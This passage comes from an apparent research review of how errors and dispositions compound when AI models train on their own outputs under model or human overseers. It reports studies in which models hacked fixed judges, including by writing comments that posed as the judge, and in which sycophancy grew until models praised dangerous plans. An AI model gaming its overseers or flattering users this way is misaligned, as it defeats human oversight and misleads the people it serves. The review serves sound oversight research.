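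The original model was badly overconfident, averaging 96 per cent confidence but 57 per cent accuracy. The researchers therefore rescaled its confidence to match its accuracy, then applied the same rescaling to the last model to see how far its calibration had moved.

| Measure | Original model | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71.1% | 70.4% |
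| Average confidence above accuracy, after rescaling | Calibrated | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy on the fifth of questions with the highest confidence | 86.7% | 80.0% |

An accuracy test would have detected almost no change. But if an overseer had trusted only the model's most confident answers, 20 per cent of the answers they accepted would have been wrong, instead of 13 per cent.

The entropy of the model's answers, a measure of their variety, fell by 60 per cent over four rounds. Sumit and colleagues traced this to two common choices in their setup. They trained on each answer twice, which pulls the model towards that answer, and they used a sampling rule that drops the least likely words at each step. The rule always picks a word whose probability is at least 95 per cent. This happened at 73 per cent of steps in the original model and 90 per cent after five rounds, so as the model became more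 confident, it also produced less varied training data.

When sampling used a cut-off and training repeated each answer, each round kept about 80 per cent of the previous round's entropy. Removing the cut-off alone raised this to 86 per cent, and training only once on each answer alone raised it to 94 per cent. With both changes, entropy stayed flat, as expected from the neutrality argument, although this result comes from only one seed.

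In another single-seed test, a model trained only on the half of its answers in which it was most confident ended up 4.6 points overconfident, while a model trained on a random half stayed calibrated. Replacing half of the model's answers with correct ones made it 19 points underconfident.

Sumit and colleagues undid most of the shift in average confidence without labels, by rescaling each model's confidence until its entropy on the test questions matched that of the calibrated original. Rescaling doesn't generally improve the ranking of answers, so the extra mistakes may remain among the most confident answers. The effects are modest, and the main comparison covers only one small model's confidence on multiple-choice questions. Still, they show that stable accuracy is weak evidence that the loop is stable.

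### Whether dispositions grow

An overseer also depends on a model's dispositions, such as whether it flatters people or gives reckless advice. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tendencies grow when models train on their own output. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

Roe and colleagues gave models one of seven traits by training them on a small set of examples. The traits were a mystical, gushing tone that they call bliss, misalignment in the form of risky financial advice, hopelessness, superstitious optimism about luck, sycophancy, misanthropy, and a belief that Nvidia shares will fall. In each later cycle, the latest model wrote the training data for the next one. Another language model scored the models' answers to 12 questions per trait from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if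 its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model given the trait.

The threshold keeps scoring noise from being mistaken for growth, but it can miss slow growth. A trait that gained two points per cycle would need eight cycles to reach the threshold.

| What the model trained on | Starting point of each cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in a chat | Original weights | Traits mostly held steady or faded |
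| Documents | Original weights | Traits grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Documents | Previous model | No growth, in tests on one model |
| Preferences for its own answers | Previous model | Traits reliably grew |
| Preferences for its own answers | Original weights | Almost no growth |

With enough chat examples, bliss persisted for at least 20 cycles without growing. With fewer examples, the results depended on small details. In one setting, luck grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples and faded almost to nothing when it had trained on 26.

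The researchers repeated a selection of chat settings, including ones in which traits had grown, with new random seeds. The trait grew in 43 of 170 repeats when they kept the first model, but in only 1 of 170 when they retrained it too. The second result makes the effect look more fragile than it is, because retraining often produced a first model without the trait. For some traits, a couple of training examples made the difference between a weak trait and a strong one. Once hopelessness was present, it grew again in 20 of 30 repeats.

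The models usually became less coherent as a trait grew. A model with the luck trait ended up writing mostly emojis, which any overseer would notice. Roe and colleagues consider this loss of coherence a natural protection, but in their own results, models whose sycophancy grew still wrote fluently and praised people for dangerous plans such as stopping their medication.

### Why preference training differs

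In the preference experiments, each example pairs two answers to the same question, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Roe and colleagues always marked the latest model's answer as preferred over the original model's, to imitate users who consistently prefer newer models. When each cycle continued from the previous model, the traits grew across a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. The answers mostly remained coherent, but their sentences became much shorter.

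Imitation learning trains a model to match its predecessor. This preference training instead trains the model to be more like its predecessor and less like the original, so every cycle pushes it further in the same direction. The method penalizes moving too far from a reference model, but the reference here was the model at the start of each cycle, so the penalty limited the change within a cycle but not the total change.

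Restarting from the original weights removed nearly all the growth. The only exception was the setup with a constant learning rate and a lot of data per cycle, where the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. In the document experiments, continuing from the previous model wasn't enough to cause growth, which suggests that the repeated push matters as much as the accumulated weights.

This qualifies Christiano's expectation that training on scores would cause less trouble than imitation. Random scoring mistakes may average out, but if an overseer slightly prefers flattering answers every time, each round may strengthen the preference. Armstrong worries about the same kind of pressure, with models becoming better and better at winning approval.

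Roe and colleagues' setup is more extreme than most real training because it rewards the newer model in every comparison. It also uses small datasets and single questions without follow-up. It therefore shows that a disposition can compound under steady pressure, but not how much pressure a real overseer would apply.

### Which biases a chain of learners amplifies

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, predict more growth than Roe and colleagues found. They use iterated learning, a theory from cognitive science of how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. Every learner starts with the same prior, a set of beliefs about which rules are likely. It sees examples from its predecessor, picks the rule that best fits both the examples and the prior, and produces examples for the next learner. Ren and colleagues prove that,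 after enough generations, the chain settles on a rule that the prior favours.

A small bias in the prior grows over generations if learners always pick the more probable rule, but not if they choose each rule as often as their beliefs imply. Suppose there are two rules, A and B, and the prior gives A 60 per cent. Each learner sees two examples produced by the previous learner, and each example points to the rule that produced it 80 per cent of the time. If learners always pick the more probable rule, they pick A whenever the examples disagree, and in the long run 90 per cent of generations use A. If they choose in proportion to their beliefs, 60 per cent do, which matches the prior. In Ren and colleagues' idealised proof, the chain would settle completely, which this small, noisy chain doesn't do.

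Several of their experiments produced the predicted growth. In one, a language model invented acronyms in each round after seeing examples from the round before. Language models tend to prefer common words, and when 4 of the 20 starting acronyms were common words, about 94 per cent of the later ones were too.

In another task, models had to work out which objects switch on a light. A model that learned only from its predecessor's examples got 4.8 of the 8 original examples right by the end. The score was 7.0 when the model also checked its own rule against those examples in each generation, and 7.7 when an outside program did the checking. An outside check can therefore limit some of the damage from drift.

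Roe and colleagues' results roughly fit this theory, though they first appear to conflict with it. They implanted traits that the original models mostly lacked, then restarted each cycle from the original weights. In iterated learning terms, every learner had the same prior, which favoured ordinary behaviour. The theory then predicts that an implanted trait should fade with few examples and last longer with many, which is roughly what happened. Their experiments are weaker evidence about biases the original model already has, such as a preference for common words, because restarting would restore those biases every time.

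Roe and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a trait did grow through imitation. In *Bias Amplification* (2025), Ze Wang and colleagues repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on political articles it had written, and its political bias increased. The experiment used an older model and a different kind of trait, so it doesn't contradict the finding that growth is rare in newer models, but it does suggest that the rate of 12 cases in 270 doesn't apply to every bias.

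Amplifying a prior can also be useful. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that generations of learners can settle on well-structured data instead of degrading. If the true rule of addition is easier for a model to learn than a set of exceptions, repeated training may similarly remove mistakes. The effect on iterated amplification therefore depends on whether the rule that is easiest for the model to learn is also the right one, which is more plausible for arithmetic than for judging what a user would want.

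Ren and colleagues also repeated preference training on a 7-billion-parameter model, with another language model as the judge. The answers became longer as training went on. When the researchers told the judge to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and the answers stayed helpful. This fix requires knowing which bias to correct, and the researchers note that hidden biases grow too.

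## Whether overseers can still judge what later rounds produce

A model's mistakes can become harder for its overseer to catch without becoming more common. This would lower r in the earlier formula for the loop, which is the share of wrong labels that the overseer repairs.

### Three kinds of overseer

An overseer can stay fixed, be retrained on fresh labels of the latest model's outputs, or be the previous round's model, in which case it changes whenever the model does. *What Is Missing* (2026) hypothesizes that a fixed overseer should give steadier feedback, while one that changes with the model may improve or deteriorate along with it. Iterated amplification combines these arrangements, because H is a person who changes slowly but relies on copies of the latest model.

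Most of the experiments use a judge model instead of a person, on problems with known answers. Most also reward the model for answers that the judge accepts, which distillation by imitation does not do. Those that do optimize more strongly for the judge's approval than the 2018 system did, and are closer to Armstrong's case, in which copies compete to produce a plan that H likes.

### A judge that never changes

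Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. A judge model read each problem and solution without seeing the correct answer, and its confidence in the solution was the reward. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80 per cent of right answers at the start, then tracked how many wrong answers it accepted over 150 to 250 training steps. The table gives the results for the smaller model.

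| Judge, with size in billions of parameters | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy on new problems, start and step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 | 43.0% | 99% | 33%, 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 | 44.9% | 99% | 33%, 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 | 26.5% | 86% | 33%, 25% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 | 45.0% | 91% | 33%, 11% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 | 16.1% | 47% | 33%, 33% |
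| OLMo-2, 7 | 26.8% | 89% | 33%, 21% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 | 28.2% | 76% | 33%, 30% |

Every judge became much less reliable, although its weights stayed the same. Some of the mistakes the judges accepted were quite ordinary. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a solution in which the 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly calculated that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41.

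Across 12 pairings of model and judge, no model gained more than 4 points in accuracy on new problems. When Wang rewarded the larger model for correct answers instead of using a judge, it gained 5.4 points, so the judges had held it back. The smaller model made no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers, so its failure to improve under the judges isn't evidence against them, but its losses in accuracy are.

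The formula illustrates how such a decline could affect amplification. Suppose each answer needs two calls, distillation copies errors faithfully, and the overseer repairs every wrong answer it rejects. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, m would rise from 0.53 to 1.7, so errors that used to fade would multiply. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, m would rise from 0.32 to 0.94, just below the threshold.

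Nearly all of these judges were at least as large as the model they judged, and some were 15 times larger, but this didn't protect them. Wang compared two pairs to see whether a wider gap delayed the problem. The pair with the wider gap failed about three times sooner, apparently because its judge started out worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across the 12 pairs, judges that started out better at this ended up accepting fewer wrong answers, but 12 pairs are too few to separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of its lead over the model. Size alone is a poor guide, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting between 47 and 89 per cent of wrong answers.

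In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Flash Lite could solve 67 per cent of the test problems. Flash started slightly below that and soon passed it. As training went on, the judge's verdicts became less accurate, and Flash's reward kept rising after its own accuracy had begun to fall.

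The model learned to write comments in its solutions as if it were the judge. These comments appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60 per cent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A human overseer would notice such comments at once, so this failure may not occur with human overseers.

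The judge stayed accurate for much longer when a second copy of the model argued that each solution was wrong. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with this critic, compared with 72.6 per cent without it and 77.3 per cent with correct answers as the reward. This partly supports Christiano's view that help from the model can keep an overseer ahead of it. But the critic can also mislead the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it learned to win almost every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The judge then failed sooner, though letting the first copy reply to the critic made up for part of the loss.

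A fixed judge doesn't always fail. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), researchers matched a judge's confidence to its accuracy on answers from four other models, then froze the judge and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B. They checked 25,600 of that model's answers per run against the answer key. The gap between reward and true accuracy stayed flat, and the average reward never exceeded the accuracy. Wang's runs used fewer answers, 9,600 to 16,000 each, so a shortage of answers doesn't explain why this judge held up. The training may, however, have changed the model less per answer.

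Whether the judge reasons before it decides may also matter. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges that didn't reason learned to exploit them heavily. Models trained against reasoning judges also got higher scores from a much larger judge, which had labelled the smaller judges' training examples but didn't reward the models directly. Those scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then suddenly. They can't show whether the models really improved or found a style that language models in general rate highly.

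A fixed overseer can also become less useful without being fooled. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) studies critic models that advise an agent on tasks such as shopping on a website. On the shopping task, the agent with a fixed critic did well early on, but its progress then slowed, and an agent whose critic trained alongside it overtook it. The researchers suggest that the agent's later mistakes were finer-grained, so advice suited to its early mistakes no longer applied.

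### A judge retrained on fresh labels

Retraining can correct much of this decline if the new labels are reliable. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied training from human feedback, in which labellers compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the main model is trained to get high scores from it. Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's scores keep rising but the answers stop improving or get worse. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected comparisons of the latest model's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model, and used it to train the main model.

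Overoptimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, quality collapsed once training had taken the main model far from its starting point, but by the fourth it stayed well above that level at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every method Wolf and colleagues tried. Even in later rounds, the reward model's scores began to diverge from the true ones as the main model moved beyond the answers in the latest comparisons.

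The researchers tried training the reward model on only the latest round's comparisons, on an equal sample from every round, and on all the comparisons together. Using all of them worked best, but training then took more compute with each round. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did worse when the models were small, but with larger models it came close by the fourth round.

The main model's starting point also mattered, and restarting it each round from the version before any reward training was the most robust choice. When each round continued from the last, the model overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, even with a better reward model. Starting partway between the old and new versions helped on average but didn't fix the worst runs. This agrees with Roe and colleagues' finding that preference training amplified traits mainly when each cycle continued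 from the previous model. In iterated amplification, however, a restarted model would have to relearn everything it gained in earlier rounds.

Wolf and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters instead of human labellers. It supplied every comparison and defined true quality, so the labels always agreed with the standard used for the final scores. The instructions didn't get harder. Their result is therefore similar to DAgger's, in that fresh labels on the learner's own outputs help when the expert stays reliable. They also explain that Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem doesn't apply, because a small change in the reward model can lead to a large change in the model trained against it.

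*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) retrained a judge for ten rounds without an outside labeller. As in R-Zero, a Challenger writes tasks and a Solver answers them, but here a judge model scores the answers, so the tasks can be open-ended. Each round, the method retrains the judge on pairs of answers and assumes which is better based on how they were produced. In some pairs, it prefers the Solver's answer to the Challenger's, because only the Solver is trained to answer well. Other pairs use iterated amplification. The Challenger splits a task into parts, the Solver answers them, and the Challenger combines the answers into one, which is assumed to be better than the Solver's direct answer.

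They then asked Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, which answer in each pair was better. In the first round it preferred the amplified answer in only 21 per cent of pairs. The figure first passed 50 per cent in the fourth round and later reached 70 to 80 per cent. The assumption about Solver and Challenger held in 88 per cent of pairs at first and about 66 per cent later, as the tasks became harder for both.

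Splitting tasks made a small model's answers worse until the model had become good at the subtasks. A loop that relied on amplification alone would have trained its judge mostly on wrong labels for three rounds. This loop had a more reliable source of labels during those rounds, much as Christiano and colleagues' loop had an overseer who could look up basic facts.

With the retrained judge, average scores rose in every round, from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. With a fixed judge, scores rose about as fast for three rounds and then levelled off, ending 1.7 points lower than with the retrained judge on checkable tasks and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. The retrained judge also improved on a separate test of judges. But Chu and colleagues checked the labels in each round and did not measure how often the judge was right about the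 Solver's latest answers. The Solver also trained for only 150 steps over the ten rounds, the same number as in the shortest of Wang's runs.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a judge and a model that adapt to each other may settle on shared shortcuts if they have no outside reference. In *J-Zero*, the judge began as a published reward model, and outside tests confirmed that the Solver had improved, so the two don't seem to have done this within ten rounds.

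Other experiments on retraining are also encouraging but shorter or less direct. In *EvoRS* (2026), signs that a model was exploiting its reward increased during training on writing tasks under two less adaptive reward systems. They stayed lower when a designer model revised the reward system in response to failures in the latest outputs. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model learns to write convincing false proofs and another learns to detect them. The model writing false proofs needed more training steps to succeed in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the detector had become harder to fool.

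### When the previous round's model is the judge

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, considers a version of iterated amplification in which a person, helped by the model's previous version, inspects the model each time the system it imitates changes. This keeps the overseer at least as capable as the systems the model has learned to imitate. Hubinger sees two ways this could still fail. The model may become more capable than those systems, because training has to compress what they do into a model that uses less compute. Even a weaker model might hide a problem, if hiding problems is easier than finding them.

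Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models against their own verdicts on school mathematics answers, while suppressing their step-by-step reasoning. The share of answers the models accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, but the share that were correct stayed at 20 per cent. The wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families, and even a strict panel drawn from three families accepted 55 per cent of them. An overseer who asks an unrelated model for a second opinion may therefore get the same wrong verdict.

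*Co-RL* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. When one model trained on its own majority answers, those answers became less accurate over time. This decline did not occur when a Qwen model and a Llama model supervised each other, and both finished about 22 points higher on a mathematics test than with self-supervision. The result may differ from Zhou's because these models compared answers that each had worked out for itself, whereas Zhou's judges assessed an answer they were given and could be swayed by a persuasive mistake.

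Judging can improve over a few rounds even without outside labels. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), a model that judges answers about images was trained on its own labels for four rounds. Its average score on two tests rose by about 10 per cent in the first round and 3 per cent in each later one. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method in which one model writes answers, judges them, and judges its own judgements. The gains slowed in later rounds, which the survey attributes to a likely shift between text written by models and text written by people. Both results come mainly from tests that don't change as the model does, so a judge could do well on them and still fall behind the model it supervises.

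### Chains of overseers

If a trusted model can check a slightly stronger one, the stronger model can then check the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, built a mathematical model of such a chain. They treat each check as a game between an overseer and a system trying to get past it, and rate both with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. An overseer with score E_G beats a system with score E_H with probability

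1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The overseer wins half the time when the scores are equal, and one game in 11 when its score is 400 points lower. As a player's general ability increases, its skill at a particular game stays flat until it can play at all, then rises in a straight line, then levels off once it has mastered the game.

Suppose the final system is Δ points above the first overseer in general ability, and n equal steps cover the distance. Suppose also that both sides' skill rises at the same rate as general ability, and that an overseer has an advantage of a points over a system of equal ability. The whole chain succeeds only if every check does, so its chance of success is

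[1/(1 + 10^((Δ/n − a)/400))]^n.

More steps make each check easier but add more chances to fail. With Δ at 800 points, the formula gives these results.

| Number of steps | No advantage | Advantage of 400 points | Advantage of 800 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

Engels and colleagues prove that a single large step is best if oversight is no easier than evasion. Small steps help only if the overseer has an advantage at equal ability, and even then too many of them lower the chance of success. The case for gradual progress in iterated amplification therefore depends on oversight being easier than evasion.

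To estimate real values, Engels and colleagues had language models play several oversight games, including one in which two models debate a question and a weaker model judges who is right. For a gap of 400 points, they estimate a 51.7 per cent chance that oversight succeeds in this game, barely better than the 50 per cent a judge would achieve by picking a side at random. Kenton and colleagues' more favourable result came from training the debaters, whereas Engels and colleagues only prompted theirs.

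Engels and colleagues simulated single checks and calculated the results for longer chains, assuming that the steps are independent. They note that dependence between steps could either compound errors or reduce them. The calculation also assumes that one failed check ruins the chain, as does daozaich's argument about missed questions. This assumption fits an irreversible act of deception better than an ordinary wrong answer, which a later overseer might still correct.

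### Human overseers

Wu and colleagues' work on summarising novels was an early attempt to use people in a similar way. A program divided each book into about 200 passages. At first, people wrote and compared summaries only for passages near the beginning of a book. When the model's summaries of these looked reasonable, the researchers added the next level, where 10 to 13 summaries became the text to summarise. They then moved on to the whole book. They had no fixed rule for changing levels and used their own judgement of whether the model was good enough.

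The people judged each summary only against the text in front of them. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries, so a faithful summary of a mistaken summary could get a high rating. For example, a character in *Pride and Prejudice* is asked for her hand in a dance, but the model, which saw only a short passage, wrote that she was asked for her hand in marriage. Someone reading only the summaries could not detect this mistake.

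People who had read the whole book rated the final summaries much lower than labellers had rated the separate steps. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries received 6 points out of 7. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to errors accumulating from level to level. But these errors built up within a single pass through a book, so they don't show how errors would grow over rounds of training.

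Labellers also agreed less often when they found the input summaries less coherent. Poor summaries at lower levels therefore made the training signal at higher levels noisier, as well as passing on mistakes. The last large model, trained with more data from all levels, was noticeably worse than the one before it. Noisy comparisons may be part of the reason, but the researchers couldn't rule out a programming error or chance. They thought letting labellers consult the original book might have reduced the accumulation of errors. Doing so would have lost some of the time saved, since reading a whole book took a labeller over 12 hours.

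*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) comes closer to measuring people's judgment over successive rounds. A model learned to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model could check, and contractors judged the solutions under time pressure. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate, and the model solved more problems. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as at the start. But the researchers trained the model specifically to write solutions that were easy to check, and the problems didn't get harder.

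No experiment has followed human overseers through many rounds while the questions became harder and their judgements trained the next model. Wu and colleagues collected human labels over many rounds but did not report how accurate the labels were in each round. We therefore do not know whether people would learn to recognise new kinds of mistakes as quickly as Wolf and colleagues' retrained reward models did, or would gradually be misled, as Wang's fixed judges were.

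## Which safeguards limit the build-up and what they cost

Designers can't assume that overseers will keep up with the model, so they need other ways to stop errors from building up. Each main proposal acts mostly on one of the three things that can shift: the questions, the labels, or the material the overseer judges.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring to a fixed teacher | Labels | Running the teacher in every round | The teacher knows no more than the model about new questions |
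| Filtering labels with a verifier | Labels | Discarded labels, and known answers for testing the verifier | The model takes on the verifier's mistakes, and rare questions disappear |
| Training on the learner's own attempts | Questions | A teacher who can correct unfinished work | The teacher misjudges work unlike its own |
| Retraining the teacher on those attempts | What the overseer sees | Extra training, and sometimes weaker skills elsewhere | Nobody knows the right answers to train it with |
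| Sending unfamiliar questions to a person | Questions | Human time, mostly spent on false alarms | The detector misses a question, or the person can't answer it |
| Worst-case methods | Questions that nobody has asked yet | Search or proof that may cost more than training | One undiscovered failure is enough |

Keeping earlier data and restarting from the original weights are cheaper, and designers can combine them with any of these.

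### Tying each round to a fixed teacher

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Recursive Meta-Distillation*, analyse a chain of models in which each one imitates a blend of a fixed original teacher, with weight α, and the previous model, with weight 1 − α. They measure a model's distance from the teacher by KL divergence, which is zero when the two give every answer the same probability. The divergence from the teacher to a blend is never more than the weighted average of the divergences to its parts, and the teacher's divergence from itself is zero. A model that copies the blend exactly is therefore at most 1 − α times as far from the teacher as its predecessor. If α is 0.3 and every model copies its blend exactly, less than 3 per cent of the original distance can remain after ten generations.

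Flouro and Chadwick describe error that grows by ε each generation when there is no fixed teacher. If an anchored model also makes a copying error of ε each generation, they expect the distance to settle within ε/α. With ε at 0.05 and α at 0.3, that limit is about 0.17, whereas the unanchored error would grow by 0.5 over ten generations and keep rising.

The prediction of steady growth depends on every error pushing the model further away, although random errors can partly cancel. The limit of ε/α is only a rough guide, because KL divergences don't always add up like ordinary distances. The paper has no experiments.

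The shrinking distance is also measured from a fixed teacher, so the best possible result is a copy of that teacher. Iterated amplification aims to surpass any teacher available at the start, but anchoring every answer to an unaided human would gradually remove whatever amplification had added.

An anchor helps more with abilities that the loop should keep than with those it should gain. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example. The company trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents and chat examples. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18 to 36 per cent, but its score for following instructions fell from 85 to 79 per cent. The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as a fixed teacher on ordinary chat requests. The instruction-following score recovered to 83 per cent, and the score on the documents rose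 further, to 41 per cent.

In the same article, when Qwen3-32B trained on its own answers without a fixed teacher, its instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. The company attributes this to sampling error, which gradually moves the model away from where it started.

In iterated amplification, anchoring to the original model could preserve habits such as admitting uncertainty while later rounds taught new subjects. But this would affect only the kinds of request used for anchoring, so Armstrong's objection about new tasks still applies.

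### How good a verifier has to be

A verifier accepts or rejects finished labels, and may be a person, a program or another model. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how accurate it must be. Let p be the share of labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier accepts a right label, and ψ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. They study a simple classifier with two possible labels and unlimited data. Trained on the accepted labels, it becomes perfectly accurate if p is below

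p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ),

and gets everything wrong if p is above it.

At this threshold, p*, right and wrong labels are equally common after filtering. The filter accepts right labels amounting to (1 − p)φ of the original set and wrong labels amounting to pψ, so right labels outnumber wrong ones exactly when p is below p*. Without a filter, the threshold is 50 per cent. The judges in Wang's experiments began by accepting 80 per cent of right answers and between 16 and 45 per cent of wrong ones, which puts p* between 83 and 64 per cent. Once a judge accepts 99 per cent of wrong answers, p* is about 50 per cent at best, so the filter gives almost no benefit.

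A fairly poor verifier can therefore make one round of training worthwhile, but a loop needs a much better one. When few labels are wrong, filtering multiplies the share of wrong labels by about ψ/φ, which replaces 1 − r in the earlier formula for the loop. If each answer needs ten calls and distillation copies errors faithfully, errors grow each round unless the verifier accepts wrong labels less than a tenth as often as right ones. Wang's best judge initially accepted them about a fifth as often, so errors would double every round.

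Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that Feng and colleagues' theory treats wrong labels as random noise. A majority of right labels protects less against consistent mistakes than against random ones. For example, a model could learn to add correctly when no carry crosses a join and wrongly when one does, even if most of its labels were right.

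Feng and colleagues tested their theory on a network that computes eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. The network's answers were correct to within 1 per cent for 20 per cent of its test matrices. A new network trained on 10 million of these answers, unchecked, did worse than the original, which had learned from only 200,000 correct examples. When a perfect check filtered the answers before training, accuracy nearly doubled. A noisy check that accepted every right answer helped once it accepted no more than about 54 per cent of the wrong ones. At that threshold, roughly two thirds of the accepted answers were still wrong.

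The network could not have done this checking itself. For 60 per cent of the matrices, at least one of its 50 proposed answers was right, but the answer it rated most probable was right for only 19 per cent.

A stronger model isn't always a better verifier either. In another test, the 2023 language model Llama-2 wrote news summaries, and the researchers kept those that a second model rated most predictable. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selections were about as useful as random ones. Llama-2's own selections were better, perhaps because it favoured examples that were easy to learn. The measured values of p* matched this ranking. Estimating p* requires a sample of labels already known to be right or wrong, which would be expensive for a question like the transit plan.

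### What filtering does over many rounds

Yi and colleagues studied what happens when a verifier repeatedly filters training examples, accepting those close to its own slightly wrong estimate of the truth. The early rounds help because the filter removes random error. But each round also moves the model towards the verifier's estimate, and with enough data the model reaches it. A stricter verifier changes only how quickly this happens. If the theory carries over to amplification and distillation, a model trained in a loop with a fixed human checker would end up sharing the checker's mistakes.

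They tested this with a generator of handwritten digits that started from 500 real pictures. They retrained it 40 times on its own pictures, keeping only the 10 per cent that a verifier rated most realistic. It scored 21.2 on a standard measure of difference from real pictures, where lower is better. A generator trained on 60,000 real pictures scored 17.6. Without the filter, the pictures became much worse. The verifier was trained on all 60,000 real pictures, so much of the improvement came from information the generator lacked. With verifiers trained on fewer real pictures, the improvement stopped early or reversed.

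Filtering can also reduce coverage. Yi and colleagues' verifier rejected more of the pictures that were hard to generate, even though the researchers set a separate quota for each digit to keep easy digits from dominating. Suppose 5 per cent of subquestions are difficult, and the filter accepts 20 per cent of their labels and 80 per cent of all others. Difficult subquestions then make up 1.3 per cent of the accepted labels. If the next round's questions are drawn in the proportions left by the filter, that share falls to 0.3 per cent after the next filtering. Fixing the mix of questions in advance prevents this second loss. Quotas can prevent both losses, but to fill them the designer has to accept weaker labels or generate many more.

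### Training on the learner's own attempts

DAgger trains a learner in the situations it reaches itself, and on-policy distillation applies this idea to language models. The learner writes an answer, the teacher gives a probability for each successive word, and training moves the learner's probabilities towards the teacher's.

On-policy distillation can require little compute. Thinking Machines Lab cites a comparison by Qwen's developers in which reinforcement learning raised a model's score on AIME problems from 55.0 to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 processor hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4 per cent in 1,800.

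*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the teacher more sparingly. The learner attempts a whole task, the teacher replaces the first wrong step, and the learner continues from there. The paper's bound on additional mistakes grows in proportion to the length of the task, not to its square. DAgger's bound grows at the same rate when mistakes are easy to recover from.

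Across eight tests, a 7-billion-parameter learner averaged 46.1 after training on corrected attempts, compared with 43.0 after imitating the teacher on the same number of tasks. Reinforcement learning then raised its average to 52.3, slightly above the 51.1 of its 72-billion-parameter teacher. Lyu and colleagues state that the method reduces compounding without eliminating it, and that it depends on the teacher's quality. They kept a correction only if the learner then finished the task correctly, so they needed tasks with known answers.

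Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Evolving Errors*, repeat the repair up to three times, each time addressing the learner's latest mistake. This improved average accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 3.6 percentage points over the best alternative, but it required reference solutions from a stronger model and a program to check answers. Later repairs get less weight because failed attempts accumulate in the text the teacher reads.

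In iterated amplification, the teacher would be the overseer working with copies of the model. This team could look for the first wrong step in an answer, but it could hardly rate every word, since each rating might take many calls to the model. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the teacher must also have new abilities to offer, not just a higher score. The team meets this condition only if breaking up questions lets it do something that the single model can't. Sriraman and colleagues' guarantee covers occasional slips by the overseer, but not a mistake that the overseer makes every time.

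### When the teacher can't follow the learner

The teacher also faces a distribution shift, because it has to judge text it would not have written. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) organises its account of the field around the question of when guidance stays reliable as the learner changes.

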